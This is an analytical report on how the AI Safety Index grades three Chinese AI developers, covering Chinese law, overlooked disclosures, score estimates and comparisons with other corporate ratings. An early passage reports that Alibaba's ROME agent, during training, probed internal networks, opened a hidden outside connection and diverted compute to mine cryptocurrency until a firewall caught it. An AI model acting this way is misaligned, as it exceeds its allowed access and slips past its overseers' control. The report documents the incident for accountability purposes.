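The same thing happens with the incident reporting indicator in the Information Sharing domain, which covers a company's public commitments and its record of reporting serious incidents to governments and other developers. The entries for US companies describe each company's own conduct, but the entries for the three Chinese companies repeat one summary of Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures and of the rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for AI-generated or AI-altered media.

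Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers must also act against users who break the law with their services, and report them. These duties carry penalties, but they mainly concern illegal content and illegal use, and do not clearly cover a model that does something dangerous on its own.

Alibaba had such an incident during a training run, when its ROME agent began probing internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. A company firewall caught it, and Alibaba's researchers described the incident in a paper. The staff summarize this under Current Harms but do not say whether Alibaba told the government, and Article 14 does not clearly require the company to do so.

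### How reviewers used the note

In Winter 2025 the reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires. The Future of Life Institute named content labeling and incident reporting, and concluded that Chinese companies had "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators.

The Future of Life Institute took a cooler tone in Summer 2026, writing of each Chinese company that "its rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership." It also reported the view that leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity."

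The sentence about ratings could mean that reviewers gave the companies extra credit because of Chinese law, or that they withheld credit because the companies were only doing what the law required. It immediately follows a remark that the company has no published safety framework, so it may apply only to the Safety Frameworks domain. In that case it has little bearing on DeepSeek, which got an F there.

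Reviewers gave some credit in that domain for signing commitments. The three Chinese companies signed industry commitments that include strengthening the assessment of misuse risks "in frontier fields," but the staff told reviewers the commitments were "just for reference." One reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic.

### Did the note raise the grades?

The grades for Information Sharing, which includes incident reporting, are the best evidence that it did.

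| Company | Summer 2025 (no note) | Winter 2025 (note introduced) | Summer 2026 (note kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | F | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | not in the Index | D+ | D |
| Anthropic | A- | A- | B+ |
| OpenAI | B | B | B- |
| Google DeepMind | B | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D- | D+ |
| xAI | C+ | C | D |

When the note first appeared, both Chinese companies already in the Index improved in this domain, and no US company did. DeepSeek's domain score rose from below 0.7 to 1.74, although it had not answered the survey.

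But the institute also made other changes in Winter 2025, any of which could have helped the Chinese companies. It moved the indicator on companies' engagement with regulation into this domain and added three others on voluntary commitments. Two reviewers, Yi Zeng and Sharon Li, joined the panel. Any gain from the note did not last, because all three companies fell in this domain in Summer 2026.

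The direct effect of the legal summaries is probably small. Suppose a reviewer gives every indicator in a domain equal weight, and the summaries lift a company from an F to an A on both watermarking and incident reporting. In Winter 2025, when Current Harms had seven indicators, the gain in overall score would have been

$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{4.0}{7}+\frac{4.0}{10}\right)\approx 0.16$$

Z.ai's overall score rose by 0.50 in that edition and DeepSeek's by 0.65, so these two indicators could explain about a third of Z.ai's rise and a quarter of DeepSeek's. The note may also have made reviewers more lenient in general, which this calculation doesn't include.

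In Summer 2026, with nine indicators in Current Harms, the same gain would be 0.14. Without it, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would still have had a D-, and DeepSeek would have tied with Mistral for last place at 0.33. The credit from the note makes up for only part of the roughly 0.4 that a company might lose by not responding to the survey.

### Fair context or unchecked credit?

There is a good case for giving companies some credit for the laws that bind them, and it would be odd to give more credit for pledges they can withdraw. A Chinese developer that ignores a binding rule risks a heavy fine or the loss of its service, while a US company that drops a voluntary promise usually risks only bad publicity. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pledges to pause development.

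Reviewers also have to rely mostly on what US companies say about themselves. If they accept Anthropic's description of its own safety tests, they can reasonably assume that Alibaba obeys a labeling law.

A company's description of its own conduct is at least about that company, whereas a law only sets out what should happen. The grading sheets include a case where it didn't. According to the Current Harms summary, Article 11 of the Interim Measures forbids AI services to collect unnecessary personal information. A few pages later, the sheets cite an official finding that Z.ai's chatbot collected more than its users had agreed to.

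Reviewers also can't use national law to distinguish between companies that are all subject to it. Three Chinese developers scored very differently on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests that regulations and company policies treat as harmful. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 0.94, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 0.86 and DeepSeek's V4 scored 0.78.

The staff treat American law differently, putting the new state laws in a separate column beside the company entries. A California law requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders helped test a new model, but the staff still describe what each US company did. They could do the same for the Chinese companies by putting Chinese law in the side column and writing "no company evidence found" where they found none. Reviewers could then give the law as much credit as they liked, and readers could see what the credit was for.

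### Who on the panel could read Chinese sources?

Of the seven reviewers in Summer 2026, only Yi Zeng has a published biography that shows a career in China. He is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and his Winter 2025 biography also listed him on a national AI governance committee. He could almost certainly read a Chinese filing or safety report without help, and he probably knows the regulations better than the note's authors do.

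The other six biographies describe careers in North America and Britain. They do not list languages, so other reviewers may read Chinese too. Any reviewer could also have machine-translated the few linked Chinese pages. Knowing that a relevant document exists is harder than translating it, and someone who follows Chinese AI policy professionally has a clear advantage there.

Zeng's knowledge of Chinese sources may not have influenced every grade. The institute assigned reviewers to domains by expertise and does not publish the assignments, so he may not have graded Information Sharing or Current Harms. If he did grade a domain, and this knowledge led him to give DeepSeek one full grade more, DeepSeek's overall score would have risen by about 0.02 if the domain had seven reviewers, or 0.06 if it had three.

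## Which Chinese disclosures and filings did the grading sheets leave out?

The most useful document missing from the grading sheets is Z.ai's first environmental, social and governance (ESG) report. Z.ai published it in English and Chinese on 19 April 2026, more than six weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The report covers the company's board, a committee that approves models, and an anonymous channel for reporting misconduct. The staff also relied on an old code of ethics for Alibaba Cloud, and they omitted the safety tests that DeepSeek published in *Nature* from the two sheets where they would matter most.

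Giving generous credit for all of these documents, and for some evidence that the staff found but gave little weight, might raise Z.ai from a D- to a D. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek would keep the same letter grades. The most detailed safety evidence on the three companies is probably in their filings with Chinese regulators, who do not publish it.

### Z.ai's reports as a listed company

Z.ai's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised the company, announced that the offering raised about HK$4.35 billion and was the world's first by a developer of large AI models. Listed companies must publish regular reports, which gives outsiders a new source of information about Z.ai. The company is listed under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, so a search for "Z.ai" on the exchange's site could easily miss these reports.

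Z.ai's prospectus, dated 30 December 2025, has little bearing on the Index. The company planned to spend about HK$2.9 billion, or 70% of the net proceeds, on research and development for its models. It planned to split the rest equally among its platform for selling access to them, partnerships and investments, and general corporate needs. The prospectus lists no separate amount for safety, though some of the research money may go to it.

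The company has also published an annual report for 2025, listed with its other filings on FinancialReports' page *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*. Under Hong Kong's corporate governance code, a listed company should have a whistleblowing system or explain why it has none, so the report is an obvious place to look for one.

Z.ai's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) is relevant to several indicators, including company structure. The grading sheet's entire entry for Z.ai on that indicator is "For-profit company." According to the ESG report, the board has nine directors, three of them independent, and four standing committees. The board met 15 times in 2025.

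These details probably should not change the grade, because the indicator concerns enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, and Z.ai describes an ordinary listed company with no such commitment. But the Future of Life Institute also told readers that Z.ai had "no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel," which was out of date when the staff sent out the sheets.

Z.ai has a Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee, which reviews models before development and again before launch. This kind of arrangement matters to the Index's reviewers, who criticised Google DeepMind because it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without its executives' agreement. Z.ai names a body that has to approve its models, but it gives no thresholds for refusing one, no example of a refusal, and no sign that the committee could overrule the chief executive.

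#### The reporting channel

Z.ai describes its channel for reporting misconduct in the part of the ESG report on bribery and corruption. A committee of senior managers oversees the channel, and employees can write to a dedicated e-mail address. Z.ai promises anonymity and protection against retaliation. It also pays cash rewards to people who give their names and key evidence that the company can verify.

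An engineer worried about a dangerous model might not think of using an anti-corruption address, and might not want to write to senior managers if those managers had approved the model. Z.ai has not published the policy behind the channel, so outsiders cannot see how the company investigates reports or whether employees may go to a regulator. But the staff gave Alibaba Cloud points for a general code of ethics and Meta points for a harassment policy, though neither company wrote its document with AI safety in mind. By the same standard, Z.ai's channel deserves more than the 0.0 it received.

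Suppose the staff had given Z.ai full marks on two of the eight items about reporting channels and one of the seven about retaliation. Its policy would then score

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{20}{8}+\frac{10}{7}+0+0+0\right)\approx 0.8$$

out of 10, between Alibaba Cloud's 0.5 and xAI's 1.0. With equal weights this would add only about 0.01 to Z.ai's overall score. Reviewers grade the whole domain, though, and might have been more generous. If they had raised Z.ai from an F to Alibaba Cloud's D- in Governance & Accountability, its overall score would have risen by up to 0.12, to about 1.00, which is the border between a D- and a D.

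Z.ai is partly responsible for this omission. The institute e-mailed its survey on 20 April, the day after the ESG report came out. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions, though it could have included a link to the report.

#### Weapons, emergencies and privacy

Z.ai also says in the ESG report that it forbids using its technology to develop lethal autonomous weapons or to conduct surveillance that infringes on citizens' privacy. Reviewers praised Anthropic for "hard red lines" on domestic surveillance, so they might have given Z.ai some credit for a similar limit under Military Use of AI. A full grade point on that indicator would add about 0.02 to Z.ai's overall score. Z.ai says it enforces its limits through user agreements and technical restrictions, but these are much weaker for models whose weights it has released.

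The report also partly supports Z.ai's survey answers on emergencies. In November 2025 the company ran drills for a data breach, tampering with core data, a database intrusion, and phishing. These fall within the year before the Summer 2026 survey, so they may be the drill that Z.ai claimed there. But they tested the response to attacks on the company's data, and none involved a model behaving dangerously. They also cannot be the drill that Z.ai claimed in the Winter 2025 survey, because answers were due on 31 October.

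Some figures in Z.ai's ESG report look too neat. It lists 37,480 training attendances in 2025, exactly 40 for each of the company's 937 employees. That would mean nobody missed a session all year, even though 445 people left the company and its three sessions on data security and privacy drew 32 attendances in total. The report also omits the official finding on the Qingyan chatbot's data collection. If the staff who prepared the grading sheets had used the report, they should have treated it with the same caution as the survey answers.

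### Alibaba's newer documents

The code of ethics that the staff scored for Alibaba Cloud dates from 2014, nine years before the company released its first Qwen model. The code refers to separate whistleblower rules, which suggested that better evidence might exist.

Newer documents were public before June 2026. Alibaba Group publishes an annual report and an ESG report every year in English and Chinese. Its financial year ends in March and the reports usually come out in the summer, so the latest ones available to the staff were from 2025. Alibaba also runs a Chinese-language website where employees, merchants and others can report corruption and similar misconduct.

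The ESG reports are the best place to start, because Hong Kong's exchange expects listed companies to describe their "whistle-blowing procedures, and how they are implemented and monitored." Z.ai published its paragraphs on reporting under the same item. Alibaba is much larger and has dealt with corruption cases for years, so its procedures are probably more detailed than a 2014 code suggests.

How far could its grade rise? Suppose the newer documents showed a policy as good as Meta's, which scored 4.7. The gain of 4.2 points, with equal weights, would add

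$$\frac{4.2}{10}\times 4.3\times\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{6}\approx 0.08$$

to the overall score, taking Alibaba Cloud from 0.87 to 0.95. That is still a D-. A smaller gain is more likely, since a corporate integrity policy would earn little on the four items about AI safety. The documents would also do nothing about the 2021 retaliation case, which reviewers counted against the company.

A group-wide policy also does not show how the Qwen team handles a concern about a model, because Alibaba Group runs online shops, logistics, cloud computing and other businesses. Google DeepMind belongs to an even larger group and has the same problem, but it answered the survey and could describe which rules apply to its employees. For Alibaba Cloud, the staff preparing the grading sheets would have had to assume that the group's rules apply.

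### DeepSeek's statement and its paper in *Nature*

DeepSeek has published very little about its governance. Two documents from September 2025 come closest to the evidence the institute was looking for.

One disclosure the grading sheets left out is a Chinese-language statement that DeepSeek posted on 1 September, the day China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect. In it, DeepSeek explains how its models work, describes the stages of training and the sources of the data, and warns that the models can make false statements. The company also says that it labels AI-generated content and forbids users to remove the labels.

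The statement is relevant to the watermarking indicator, where the staff gave DeepSeek a "Yes" based only on national law. They could have cited the company's own claim as well, although the answer would still be "Yes." The statement could also have shown reviewers that DeepSeek explains some of its practices to Chinese users. It would have little other effect, because none of the Index's 37 indicators covers plain explanations of how a model works.

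The other document, the R1 paper in *Nature*, contains real safety results. Daya Guo and colleagues published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in September 2025. It was the first paper on a major language model to be peer reviewed by a leading journal, and it has more on safety than the preprint DeepSeek released in January.

The DeepSeek team tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and its own questions, in many languages, and against jailbreaks. It rated R1 alone as moderately safe, roughly on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and rated it much higher with the filtering system that DeepSeek uses in its own service. People who download R1 don't get those filters, so the lower rating matters more for an open model.

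The staff cited no DeepSeek papers in the Risk Assessment and Current Harms sheets, so the *Nature* paper is in neither. They may have left it out because the Risk Assessment domain covers each company's current flagship, which for DeepSeek was V4 by June 2026. That would be a fair reason, but the staff did not apply it evenly, because their entry on fine-tuning still links to R1.

The paper fitted the Winter 2025 edition better, since R1 was then the model the institute listed for DeepSeek, but it would still have met only part of the domain's requirements. Most of its tests measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what the model could do for an attacker who has got past the refusals. The two are related, but a model can refuse 99% of requests for help with a pathogen and still be very useful to someone who gets an answer to one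 of the other 1%.

### Evidence that the staff found but discounted

The staff did find some Chinese evidence that earned the companies little credit. For example, Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5 gave a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The staff recorded the score under cybersecurity risk and added that it was "not related to risk assessment."

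In the same row of the sheet, the staff list CyberGym among the tests that Anthropic ran to assess the cyber risks of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic used its score to help judge how dangerous the model was, while Z.ai reported its score as an achievement. The staff were right to distinguish the two uses, but Z.ai's score of 43.2% is still evidence about a dangerous ability, and a reviewer might reasonably have given the company slight credit for publishing it.

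#### The industry commitments

The larger case is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024, which the staff told reviewers were "just for reference." *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) gives the clearest English account. DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the commitments, promising to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal bodies responsible for security.

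Singer found that the text closely resembles the commitments that Western companies and Z.ai had made in Seoul seven months earlier, with some identical wording. The Chinese version goes further on protecting data and infrastructure, and it has a line on safety measures for open-source models, which matters for companies that release their weights. It is weaker in the area covered by the Index's Safety Frameworks domain. Its signatories did not promise to set red lines for dangerous abilities or to say what they would do if a model crossed one, as the Seoul signatories had.

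The reviewers were therefore right to give the Chinese commitments little credit under Safety Frameworks. They had less reason to discount them under Information Sharing, where one indicator records who signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud get no credit there, although both signed the Chinese commitments, which have much of the same content. If a reviewer gave them a D on that indicator for signing the Chinese commitments, each company's overall score would rise by about 0.02.

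The commitments are voluntary, but they also have official backing. A research institute under the industry ministry announced them, and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the ministry guides, organised the effort. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations from 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 might reasonably expect similar commitments to become law.

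That argument is about the future, however, and to give credit now, reviewers would need to know what the signatories have done since signing. Singer wrote only a month after the signing and describes no duty to report progress. Statements by the companies to the alliance would be far better evidence than their signatures, and the staff should look for them for the next edition.

The staff could also get help with the search. None of the outside groups whose work the Future of Life Institute used specialises in China. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, publishes English-language surveys called *State of AI Safety in China*, which cover government policy, technical research and industry practice. These surveys are weaker evidence than a company's own documents, but the staff can learn from them that a document exists, which could help most where they wrote that they had found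 nothing.

### What a Chinese filing shows

The three developers have also told the Chinese government a lot about their models. Companies that offer AI services to the public in China may need to make two kinds of filing (bei'an) with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

The older kind of filing covers algorithms and dates from 2022. Within ten working days of launching a service that could influence public opinion, a provider must submit the algorithm's type, its field of use, and the company's own assessment of its security. Regulators then have 30 working days to register the algorithm or explain why they will not. The public register shows the algorithm's name, type and purpose, the company, the product that uses it, and a filing number.

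The newer kind covers generative AI services and is much more demanding. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The company assesses its own service, usually by the method in the national standard on basic security requirements.
2. It applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. The application includes the assessment, the rules that its data labellers follow, its list of blocked keywords, and a bank of test questions.
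3. Provincial officials review the papers and put questions to the model themselves.
4. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the national office, which decides.
5. The national office adds the service to a public list and issues a filing number, which the company has to display.

The list gives each service's name, company, province, filing number and date. It includes no test results, and regulators do not publish the assessments.

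The 2024 version of the standard gives a good idea of what the unpublished assessments contain. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the company's question bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and infringement of intellectual property, but not help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

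Z.ai's ESG report shows how a company meets such requirements. The company says it has a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, gives extra weight to mainstream media in its training data, and writes its labelling rules to match "core socialist values." Z.ai calls this large effort part of ethics and safety, but most of it has little to do with the dangers in the Index's Risk Assessment domain.

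#### Could the filings change a grade?

The filings fit best under the indicator for external testing before release. Reviewers give US companies credit when a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute tests a model. Officials in Beijing or Zhejiang who question a chatbot before its launch are also external testers, even if they are looking for different things. If a reviewer thought this worth a D on that indicator, each of the three Chinese companies would gain about 0.03 overall.

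There are good reasons not to give more credit. The indicator is about independent experts with meaningful access, and a regulator that mostly checks political content offers little assurance about cyberattacks. The public list also does not show which version of a model officials tested. Regulators approved Z.ai's chatbot in the first group of services, in August 2023, but that approval does not show whether anyone has tested GLM-5.

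Future filings may be more relevant. The Future of Life Institute's note to reviewers mentions the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a policy document with no legal force that recommends regular safety testing and warns about AI spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The institute takes the framework as a sign that the government intends to write national standards on such risks. If it does, Chinese companies may start giving regulators the evidence that the Index's reviewers look for. But unless more of each filing is published, reviewers would still see only a name, a number and a date.

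### Sorting the documents

The table sorts the evidence into four classes. "Missed" means the document was public and relevant, but the staff do not appear to have used it. Some missed documents would have changed very little.

| Evidence | Public before 3 June 2026? | Used in the sheets? | Indicator it bears on | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's ESG report | Yes, April 2026 | No sign of it | Whistleblowing policy; military use | Missed |
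| Alibaba's recent annual and ESG reports | Yes, 2025 | No, the staff scored a 2014 code | Whistleblowing policy | Missed |
| Safety tests in DeepSeek's *Nature* paper | Yes, September 2025 | Not in Risk Assessment or Current Harms | Dangerous-capability tests, for an older model | Missed |
| DeepSeek's statement on its models | Yes, September 2025 | Not in the watermarking entry | Watermarking | Missed |
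| Concordia AI's surveys | Yes | Not named among the institute's sources | Several, as a guide to other documents | Missed |
| GLM-5's CyberGym score | Yes | Yes | Dangerous-capability tests | Found but discounted |
| AI Safety Commitments | Yes, December 2024 | Yes | Seoul commitments; safety frameworks | Found but discounted |
| Z.ai's prospectus | Yes, December 2025 | No sign of it | None directly | Public but irrelevant |
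| Entries in the two public registers | Yes | No, only the duty to file | External testing, barely | Public but irrelevant |
| Security assessments, keyword lists and test questions | No | No | Benchmarks; external testing | Filed but confidential |

Language explains only a small part of this, since the staff could have read four of the five missed items in English. The exception, DeepSeek's statement, would hardly have changed a grade. The staff seem to have looked mainly where US developers publish safety material, such as system cards and company blogs. Z.ai and Alibaba published some of their safety material in reports for investors, and DeepSeek published its own in a scientific journal. Searching in Chinese would help, and so would regularly checking stock exchange filings.

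The combined effect on the scores is small, even if reviewers had raised Z.ai to a D- in Governance & Accountability, accepted Alibaba's policy as equal to Meta's, and given each company one more grade point on every other indicator where this evidence could justify it. DeepSeek would gain about 0.07 and reach 0.54, still an F. Alibaba Cloud would gain about 0.12 and reach 0.99, still a D-. Z.ai would gain up to 0.19 and reach 1.07, a D. This estimate is generous to all three because it assumes that reviewers would take the companies at their word and had given them no credit in these areas before.

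### Where the sheets were right

The staff reported that none of the three companies had published a safety framework, and nothing in these documents contradicts them. Z.ai told the institute in its 2026 survey answers that it had not published one. The risk management chapter of its ESG report covers market, credit, operational, compliance and strategic risks. Z.ai does not name an ability that would make a model too dangerous to release.

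The entries on dangerous-capability tests are also accurate for the current flagships. Apart from the CyberGym score, none of the documents contains results on biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous behavior for GLM-5, V4 or the Qwen model that the staff assessed. Z.ai says that it tests its models and that a team attacks them to find weaknesses. The Risk Assessment domain is graded on evidence of completed tests, so the staff had good reason to leave out such descriptions of process.

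The entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are also blank for trials with human volunteers, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. Most other companies' entries are blank too. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company in the Index ran such a trial on its assessed flagship model, so the three companies' blanks are accurate and put them no further behind Anthropic or OpenAI.

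The grading sheets also correctly stated that no Chinese developer has a public whistleblowing policy for AI safety. Employees can report bribery through Z.ai's e-mail address or Alibaba's reporting site, but neither company has told them where to report a safety problem such as a model that deceives its testers.

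## How do other ratings treat silent companies and documents in other languages?

Other raters mostly avoid treating a company's silence as proof of bad practice. Some write up the public evidence and let the company correct it, while others just record that the company did not answer. Of these practices, the AI Safety Index would benefit most from sending companies a draft to correct. DeepSeek has never answered the Index's survey, but it gave feedback when a Stanford-led research team sent it a draft report.

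*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition of an annual score of how much AI developers disclose. Two ratings from outside AI are also useful comparisons. Ranking Digital Rights rates technology companies on privacy and free expression, and its *Why Won't Chinese Companies Talk to Us?* explains how it deals with Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. CDP, the environmental non-profit that sends out the *Letter to the Board* each year, asks companies to report on matters such as climate change and water, then scores their answers.

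| Rating | Source of the evidence | If the company does not reply | Chance to respond | Chinese-language material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | A report by the company or by the research team | The team writes the report or leaves the company out | Every scored company gets a draft | A Chinese-speaking author reads it |
| Ranking Digital Rights | The company's public policies | The group rates the policies anyway | Every company may review and comment | The group rates home-market policies |
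| CDP | The company's answers to a questionnaire | An F, or "Did not disclose" under the 2026 rules | Appeal after scoring | CDP scores answers in Chinese |

### Who writes the report when a developer declines?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. They cover subjects such as the cost of building a model and whether the company discloses a whistleblower protection policy. The team has collected the evidence differently in each edition:

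- In 2023, it gathered public information on ten companies, scored it, and sent the companies their scores to dispute.
- In 2024, it asked companies to write their own reports, in which they could publish new information. It contacted 19 companies, and 14 sent reports.
- In 2025, it contacted 23 companies and received only seven reports. It wrote reports for six more, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and left out the other ten.

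The team wrote reports for companies it considered too important to leave out. A less prominent developer could therefore avoid a low score by not answering. Z.ai did not reply in 2025 and has no score.

In the AI Safety Index, Z.ai always answers the survey and DeepSeek never does, so neither company seems to have a fixed policy towards foreign raters. DeepSeek may be more willing to deal with university researchers than with a campaign group. Correcting a draft that will be published anyway may also be easier than filling in a blank form.

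A company that discloses nothing on an indicator scores zero, which is fair because the rating measures only disclosure. Companies can also explain why they left an indicator blank. Anthropic, for example, described the missing information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists which reports the companies wrote and which the team wrote, so readers can also see who supplied the evidence.

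### What a company loses by not reporting

In 2025, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25. IBM's score of 95 accounts for some of the gap, but the first group still averages 47 without it.

Wan and colleagues give two explanations for why companies that write their own reports score higher. A company can include information that outsiders could not have found, and companies that decline to write a report may also be less open in general. To separate the two, the team looked at six indicators for which it could find the evidence itself in public material, such as terms of use and downloadable model weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5.

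On public material, the second group scored about three-quarters as much as the first, compared with less than half overall. General secrecy probably explains part of the difference, and the missing reports explain much of the rest. The split is very rough because it is based on only 13 companies and six indicators.

The gap was widest for facts about how companies build their models, such as training data and computing power. On these, companies without their own reports got only about a quarter as many points as those with them. Companies seldom publish such facts unless asked. The same is true of much of what the AI Safety Index's survey covers, though only a minority of the Index's indicators depend on the survey answers.

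### What happened when companies saw a draft

The team sent a draft to all 13 companies, whether or not they had written a report. The draft contained the evidence, a score for each indicator and the reason for it. The companies had one week for a first response, and many then exchanged long e-mails with the team or met with them online.

On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on 18.9 of the 100 indicators, and scores rose by 9.7 points. A few of the changes came from the team making its scoring more consistent. The largest gain was 19 points, for AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that had written its own report. Even a company that supplies its own evidence can therefore gain from seeing how raters read it.

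DeepSeek and Anthropic had not written reports but gave feedback on the drafts they received. The team does not say what DeepSeek changed or how many points it gained. Alibaba also received a draft, but the team does not list it among the companies that engaged.

### Did the team miss Chinese documents?

Some documents on Alibaba and DeepSeek existed only in Chinese, so a Chinese-speaking author marked the passages relevant to each indicator. A Chinese speaker on the team also did an extra round of searching for both companies.

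Wan and colleagues warn that searching Google in English may have made some information harder to find. US companies outscored others mainly on usage data, monitoring of models after release, and accountability. The team acknowledges that part of this gap may reflect its search methods or its Western idea of accountability. For instance, Chinese companies may work with their government through channels that the indicators do not cover.

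The team also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources for the six companies without their own reports, which gives some idea of how much human searchers miss. The agent found relevant information that the people had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, with a range of 8 to 17. It missed information that the people had found on an average of eight.

For Alibaba, the agent found more than the human searchers on 16 indicators, and the human searchers found more on another 16. The human searchers missed evidence on only slightly more indicators than average, and the other companies in the test were mostly American or French, so they seem to have missed a lot about every company. But the team does not say which of the agent's finds were in Chinese, or how many of them earned a point. A better test of language bias would be to score the same Chinese company twice, once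 from its English documents alone and once from everything it has published.

The agent also returned material that looked relevant but was not, and people with expert knowledge had to check it.

### Ratings that need no reply

SaferAI, which supplies the AI Safety Index with evidence on safety frameworks, also rates the frameworks. Its *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses those of twelve developers. The median score is about 18%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%.

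Semafor reported that 0% on SaferAI's scale means a framework does not mention the principle at all. This also scores silence as zero, though a company may do something that its framework leaves out. But SaferAI is rating the framework itself, so an omission is a fault in the document being rated.

SaferAI has nothing to score for the three Chinese developers, but the AI Safety Index still gives each of them a letter grade for Safety Frameworks. It is reasonable to demand that a leading developer publish a framework, so a low grade there is easier to defend than a low grade for a whistleblowing policy the graders have not seen.

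AI Lab Watch, the tracker that the Index's staff used for safety research, also does not require companies to reply. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, compiled its scorecard from public information. This approach takes few resources and avoids non-response, but it depends heavily on what one person can find and read.

### Ranking Digital Rights and the Chinese platforms

Ranking Digital Rights rates companies on the policies that apply in their home markets, according to its *2020 RDR Index methodology*, the edition that added Alibaba. It rates Facebook on its privacy policy for US users and a Chinese platform on its policy for users in China. The Chinese platform's policy is normally in Chinese, so the raters cannot rely on an English page written for foreign customers.

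Ranking Digital Rights writes to every company during its research and invites it to comment on its evaluation. Nearly all the digital platforms it rates have agreed to talk in recent years, but Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent almost never reply, even with a short acknowledgement. Other digital rights groups have told Ranking Digital Rights that they have had no more success with these companies.

The group thinks this silence is deliberate, because the three companies earn most of their money in China, where criticism from abroad does them little harm, and because contact with a foreign organisation can be politically risky. It also says that Chinese businesses became reluctant even to acknowledge groups like itself after a 2017 law on foreign non-governmental organisations. The Future of Life Institute is a foreign non-governmental organisation too.

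ByteDance owns both TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. After the group published an evaluation of the company in 2021, TikTok's US staff responded actively, but Douyin's staff in Beijing did not. The apps serve different markets, and the group had explained its intentions in both English and Chinese, so language was probably not the main obstacle.

Raters can record progress by companies that don't reply to them, if they read what those companies publish. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which rarely reply, made the most progress in the 2025 edition of the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index*, mostly because of better governance disclosures. Global Voices' *Global digital rights report reveals unexpected boost in transparency from Chinese tech* (2025) also reported major gains for all three. But they still disclosed nothing about government demands to remove content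 or hand over user data, perhaps the most sensitive subject the index covers.

### What CDP's F means

CDP scores only the answers companies give to its questionnaire. It generally ignores links and attachments, so its staff do not search for evidence on a company that does not respond. In 2025, on behalf of over 640 investors, it asked more than 31,500 organisations to respond.

Until recently, CDP gave an F to companies that did not answer its questionnaire or gave too little information. CDP stated that the grade "does not indicate a failure in environmental stewardship." The lowest grade for a completed answer is a D-, so no company could get an F for poor environmental practice. Without that explanation, a reader could easily take the F as a judgment of the company's environmental record.

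CDP seems to have adopted the same view. Its 2026 rules label a silent company "Did not disclose", and CDP now says that companies that miss the deadline receive no score. The rules give no reason for the change.

The F was not a very strong threat. Portala (2022), in *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows*, reported that more than 29,500 companies got one that year. Direct requests from investors seem to work better. CDP says that companies approached by investors in its Non-Disclosure Campaign are more than twice as likely to disclose. That is CDP's own figure, and investors may pick companies that were already likely to agree. Investor requests might still work better on Alibaba than another e-mail from the Future of Life Institute, though not on DeepSeek, which has no public shareholders.

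CDP also lets companies that disclose for the first time keep their score off its website, so a cautious company can try the process before its score is made public. The AI Safety Index has no such option.

Language is a smaller barrier at CDP, which scores answers in English, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and Portuguese, but no other language. Companies that think their score is wrong can appeal to a separate oversight team, whose decision is final. In 2026 CDP plans to send companies their scores and publish them in the same week, which leaves little time to appeal before publication. CDP leaves scores under appeal off its public list.

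A company based in China pays at least 8,675 yuan, or roughly US$1,200, to disclose through CDP in 2026, according to CDP's *FAQs*. The AI Safety Index's survey is free, so a fee cannot explain why Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek do not answer it.

### Would these remedies work for the AI Safety Index?

#### A questionnaire in Chinese

Translating the 35 questions into Chinese would take a few days, and the institute would need someone to read the answers. The translation is worth doing but probably would not bring in many more replies, since Douyin did not reply when approached in Chinese and Z.ai already answers in English. CDP accepts answers in Chinese but gives no figures on whether this has increased the number of Chinese respondents.

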